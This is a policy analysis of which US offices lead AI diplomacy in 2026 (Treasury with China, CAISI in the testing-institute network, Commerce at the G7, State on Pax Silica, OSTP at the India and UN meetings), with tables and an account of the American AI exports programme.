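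A sensible compromise would keep Bessent as the senior negotiator but give the technical experts their own meetings on a fixed schedule. CAISI could lead the American group, with State and the NSA checking what it shares. The incident channel should have its own staff and operate whether or not the trade talks are going well. Bessent may be able to propose this in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. They are also likely to discuss the future of the tariff truce there, according to AsiaOne.

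## Talks with allies and international bodies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads AI diplomacy only with China. In talks with allies and international bodies, the US lead depends on the forum.

| Forum | American lead | Why that office | What was agreed | What the US declined or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government testing institutes | CAISI | Founded the network and employs the testers | Shared practices for evaluating models | Not listed in the second and third joint tests |
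| G7 talks on access to advanced models, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Had imposed the restrictions and could ease them | More talks among finance ministers and cyber experts | No public promise of access |
| Pax Silica | State Department | Runs economic diplomacy | Non-binding declarations on supply chains and AI policy | Binding obligations |
| Promotion of American AI security standards | ONCD | Advises the president on cyber diplomacy | No known agreement of its own | Nothing on the public record |
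| India summit, February 2026 | OSTP | Its director headed the delegation | Non-binding Delhi Declaration | Global governance of AI |
| United Nations dialogue, July 2026 | OSTP | Sent the American speaker | No known American commitment | Central control by international bodies |

### The network of testing institutes

In November 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's ten members, which are not bound by a treaty, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, founded the network. In 2025, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, instructed CAISI to represent American interests abroad, which gives it a reason to stay in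 the network.

The members mainly compare how they test AI models. If British testers give a model ten attempts at a task and American testers give it one, they can report very different scores.

American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first joint exercise, a pilot for later ones, before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text.

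Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025, which tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers. Simply translating a test designed in English can therefore give misleading results. The third exercise, in mid-2025, covered AI agents that might leak private data, commit fraud or hack. It was mostly about how to run such tests and was not meant to rank the models.

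The network's reports on the second and third exercises list participants from the other nine members but none from the United States. American involvement in joint testing had therefore shrunk well before the White House took closer control of CAISI in 2026.

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego, where they confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new purpose is also narrower, since a government can measure what a model can do without committing to any view of which risks are acceptable.

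The members published their first list of agreed testing practices and open questions on 13 February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the preliminary consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts.

The United States remained a member of the network through the changes of 2026, at least formally. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists it as a member. The network completed its first full guidance document when it met in Seoul that summer, after CAISI had been through three leaders. The document tells outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full ability. It builds mostly on a NIST guide, according to the same paper.

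The three follow-up papers that UK AISI describes came from Singapore, Canada and France. Canada argued in its paper that evaluators should be as open as possible and hold back only sensitive details, such as working jailbreaks. CAISI had reportedly been told to do the opposite a few weeks earlier.

### CAISI and the British institute

CAISI's closest foreign partner is Britain's AI Security Institute. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that December the institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model.

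Under a technology agreement that Trump signed in Britain in September 2025, the institutes were to work on measurement together and exchange staff. Similar agreements with Japan and South Korea followed in October. The United States suspended the British deal in December over a trade dispute, but the institutes kept cooperating and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

That report is better evidence of a working partnership than formal membership is, because two governments had to agree on tests, run them and approve a text within days. However, it concerned a Chinese model, and no comparable joint report on an American model released in 2026 is public.

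### The G7 and access to American models

Lutnick led the talks on access because he had imposed the restrictions, barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, on 15 June. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed a way round the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick, according to three unnamed diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Under the proposal, a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get access.

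The allies had reason to ask, since no European bank had been given Mythos and the EU wanted to study it. An unnamed White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

On the last day the leaders had lunch with 11 technology executives. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said afterwards that the G7 would create a platform for democracies to define standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI had pushed for something similar. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, was warier. He says in Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) that owning and enforcing the standards is a way for American companies to become "unassailable" abroad. Mistral competes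 with those companies, but his objection is fair because most Western frontier developers are American.

The leaders put much less in writing. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, and asks the G7's cyber expert group to share information on frontier models. It does not mention trusted partners. Treasury and the Bank of England chair the expert group, so Bessent's department received much of the follow-up, although it was Lutnick who had discussed access.

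*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaders' texts also left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers.

Lutnick eased the controls nine days after the summit. His list of approved organisations resembled the company version of the trusted-partners idea, but the decision was his own. By then, the episode had strengthened the case for relying less on the United States. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that the other G7 members intend to cooperate with Washington while building their own AI industries.

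### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Helberg and six partner countries signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The work suits the State Department because it consists of persuading other governments. The declaration is not binding, so it doesn't need approval from Congress.

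Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to the coalition, including the EU, after a second summit in Washington in June 2026. The United States and 34 others also signed a statement on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

The most concrete project is PaxPass, a system that checks shippers and cargo in advance to move AI hardware and minerals through ports faster. It begins with a pilot in Panama. The US government has committed $50 million to it, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The money comes from a fund Congress created under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking.

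In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics call the coalition unfocused and too centred on the United States, and question why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Other parts of Trump's foreign policy also work against it. When Helberg defended Pax Silica before a House committee in February, the administration was imposing tariffs on some of the allies it was courting and antagonising others over Greenland and Canada, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026).

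### India and the United Nations

Michael Kratsios, the science adviser and director of OSTP, led the US delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Helberg and William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, went with him. No statute reserves that role for the science adviser. Kratsios's office helped write the administration's AI strategy, and the summit was mostly about getting countries to use AI.

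In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He criticised the UN's new AI forum for its "atmosphere of fear" and offered countries American technology that they could own and control. The initiatives he announced belonged to other offices. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank, the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and NIST would help industry develop standards for AI agents.

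The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

OSTP also took the lead at the UN. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. The next day the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

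Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at OSTP, spoke for the United States when all 193 member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for the forum's first session. She talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. By sending a working-level official, the United States could take part without giving the forum much prestige.

It also left room for other countries to act. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. More countries had signed Helberg's June statement, but China's organisation, unlike a statement, is due to have staff and a headquarters.

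### Security standards

ONCD's claim to a role in AI diplomacy comes from its founding statute, which makes the director an adviser to the president on diplomatic efforts to build international agreement about how states should behave in cyberspace. The director can therefore influence what American officials promote, but the State Department does most of the negotiating.

Little is publicly known about what ONCD has achieved abroad on AI. One of the few detailed products so far is a list of the minimum information that should accompany an AI system, so that a user can quickly check whether it contains a faulty component. Other governments did much of the work on the list, with Germany and Italy negotiating the text for the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published it in May.

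Commerce has a more direct way to spread American standards, because it decides which companies get government help to sell AI abroad. Its selection criteria include security in line with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a comparable standard. Commerce must consult OSTP and the departments of State, War and Energy on these selections, but it is not required to consult ONCD.

### Exporting American AI systems

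The programme began with an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* divides the work as follows:

| Office | Role |
|---|---|
| Commerce | Runs the programme, invites proposals and selects the packages |
| State | Chairs the group that coordinates federal loans, guarantees and investment; writes the export strategy; coordinates American participation in related international initiatives |
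| OSTP | Advises on the programme and the selections; has a seat on State's financing group |

A consortium must offer a "full stack" of five layers: hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American. Companies from countries such as China cannot take part. A foreign company can supply the main hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only for a package meant for its own country.

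Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted an AI system for its hospitals. Commerce's trade staff could present one of the selected packages. If the ministry chose it, Commerce's export control bureau would prioritise the licence application for the chips, and State could ask federal lenders to consider a loan. The bureau and the lenders could still refuse, because selection guarantees neither a licence nor money. The deal would not need OSTP's approval.

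Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, three times what Commerce had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that Commerce and State were short of staff for this kind of work. Commerce had planned to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, which meant September for the last ones, but it did not announce the 33 winning consortia until mid-November.

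Just 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead all 33, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. If the imaginary Kenyan ministry already had a data centre, this route would suit it better.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme to advance foreign policy, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The list of winners alone does not show which of these the programme is doing. Microsoft needs little help reaching foreign governments, but federal loans could win over a poorer country that would otherwise buy from China.

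### Where the messages clashed

American officials have mostly agreed about global governance. In September 2025 the State Department said it wanted international approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. NIST used the same phrase five months later to explain why CAISI belonged to the testing network. Kratsios's rejection of central control is compatible with both voluntary technical work and a non-binding declaration.

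That September, Trump said he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role" in a plan to use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. He sounded friendlier to the UN, but he was talking about this specific plan, so it was less of a contradiction than it seemed.

Helberg said on 1 June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing cooperation on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. It had not yet decided how far to cooperate with allies on security, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron announced a G7 platform to define standards.

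The worst clash was over foreign access to American AI. In February Kratsios promised foreign buyers of American data centres, "They build it; it's yours." Lutnick's June letter then cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. While Fable was still unavailable, Helberg told the Pax Silica summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Asked about Anthropic, a State Department representative said that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

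In principle, a country that buys chips and downloads an open-weight model can keep using both if the US government changes its policy. Kratsios was mainly talking about that kind of ownership. A country that rents access to a closed model can lose that access overnight. Foreign buyers needed someone to explain this difference before June.

A single lead would not necessarily have prevented the clash between Commerce's export programme and its export controls, because Lutnick was responsible for both.

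Having several leads makes sense where the subjects are separate, as with CAISI's model testing and Helberg's work on Panamanian customs. It works less well when an ally's request involves more than one of them. A French bank that wanted early access to the next Mythos might need Anthropic's agreement and a Commerce licence, and perhaps a place among the trusted partners chosen under the unpublished testing framework. Its finance ministry would normally take such a problem to Treasury, and its diplomats would take it to State, but in June the allies went to Lutnick at dinner.
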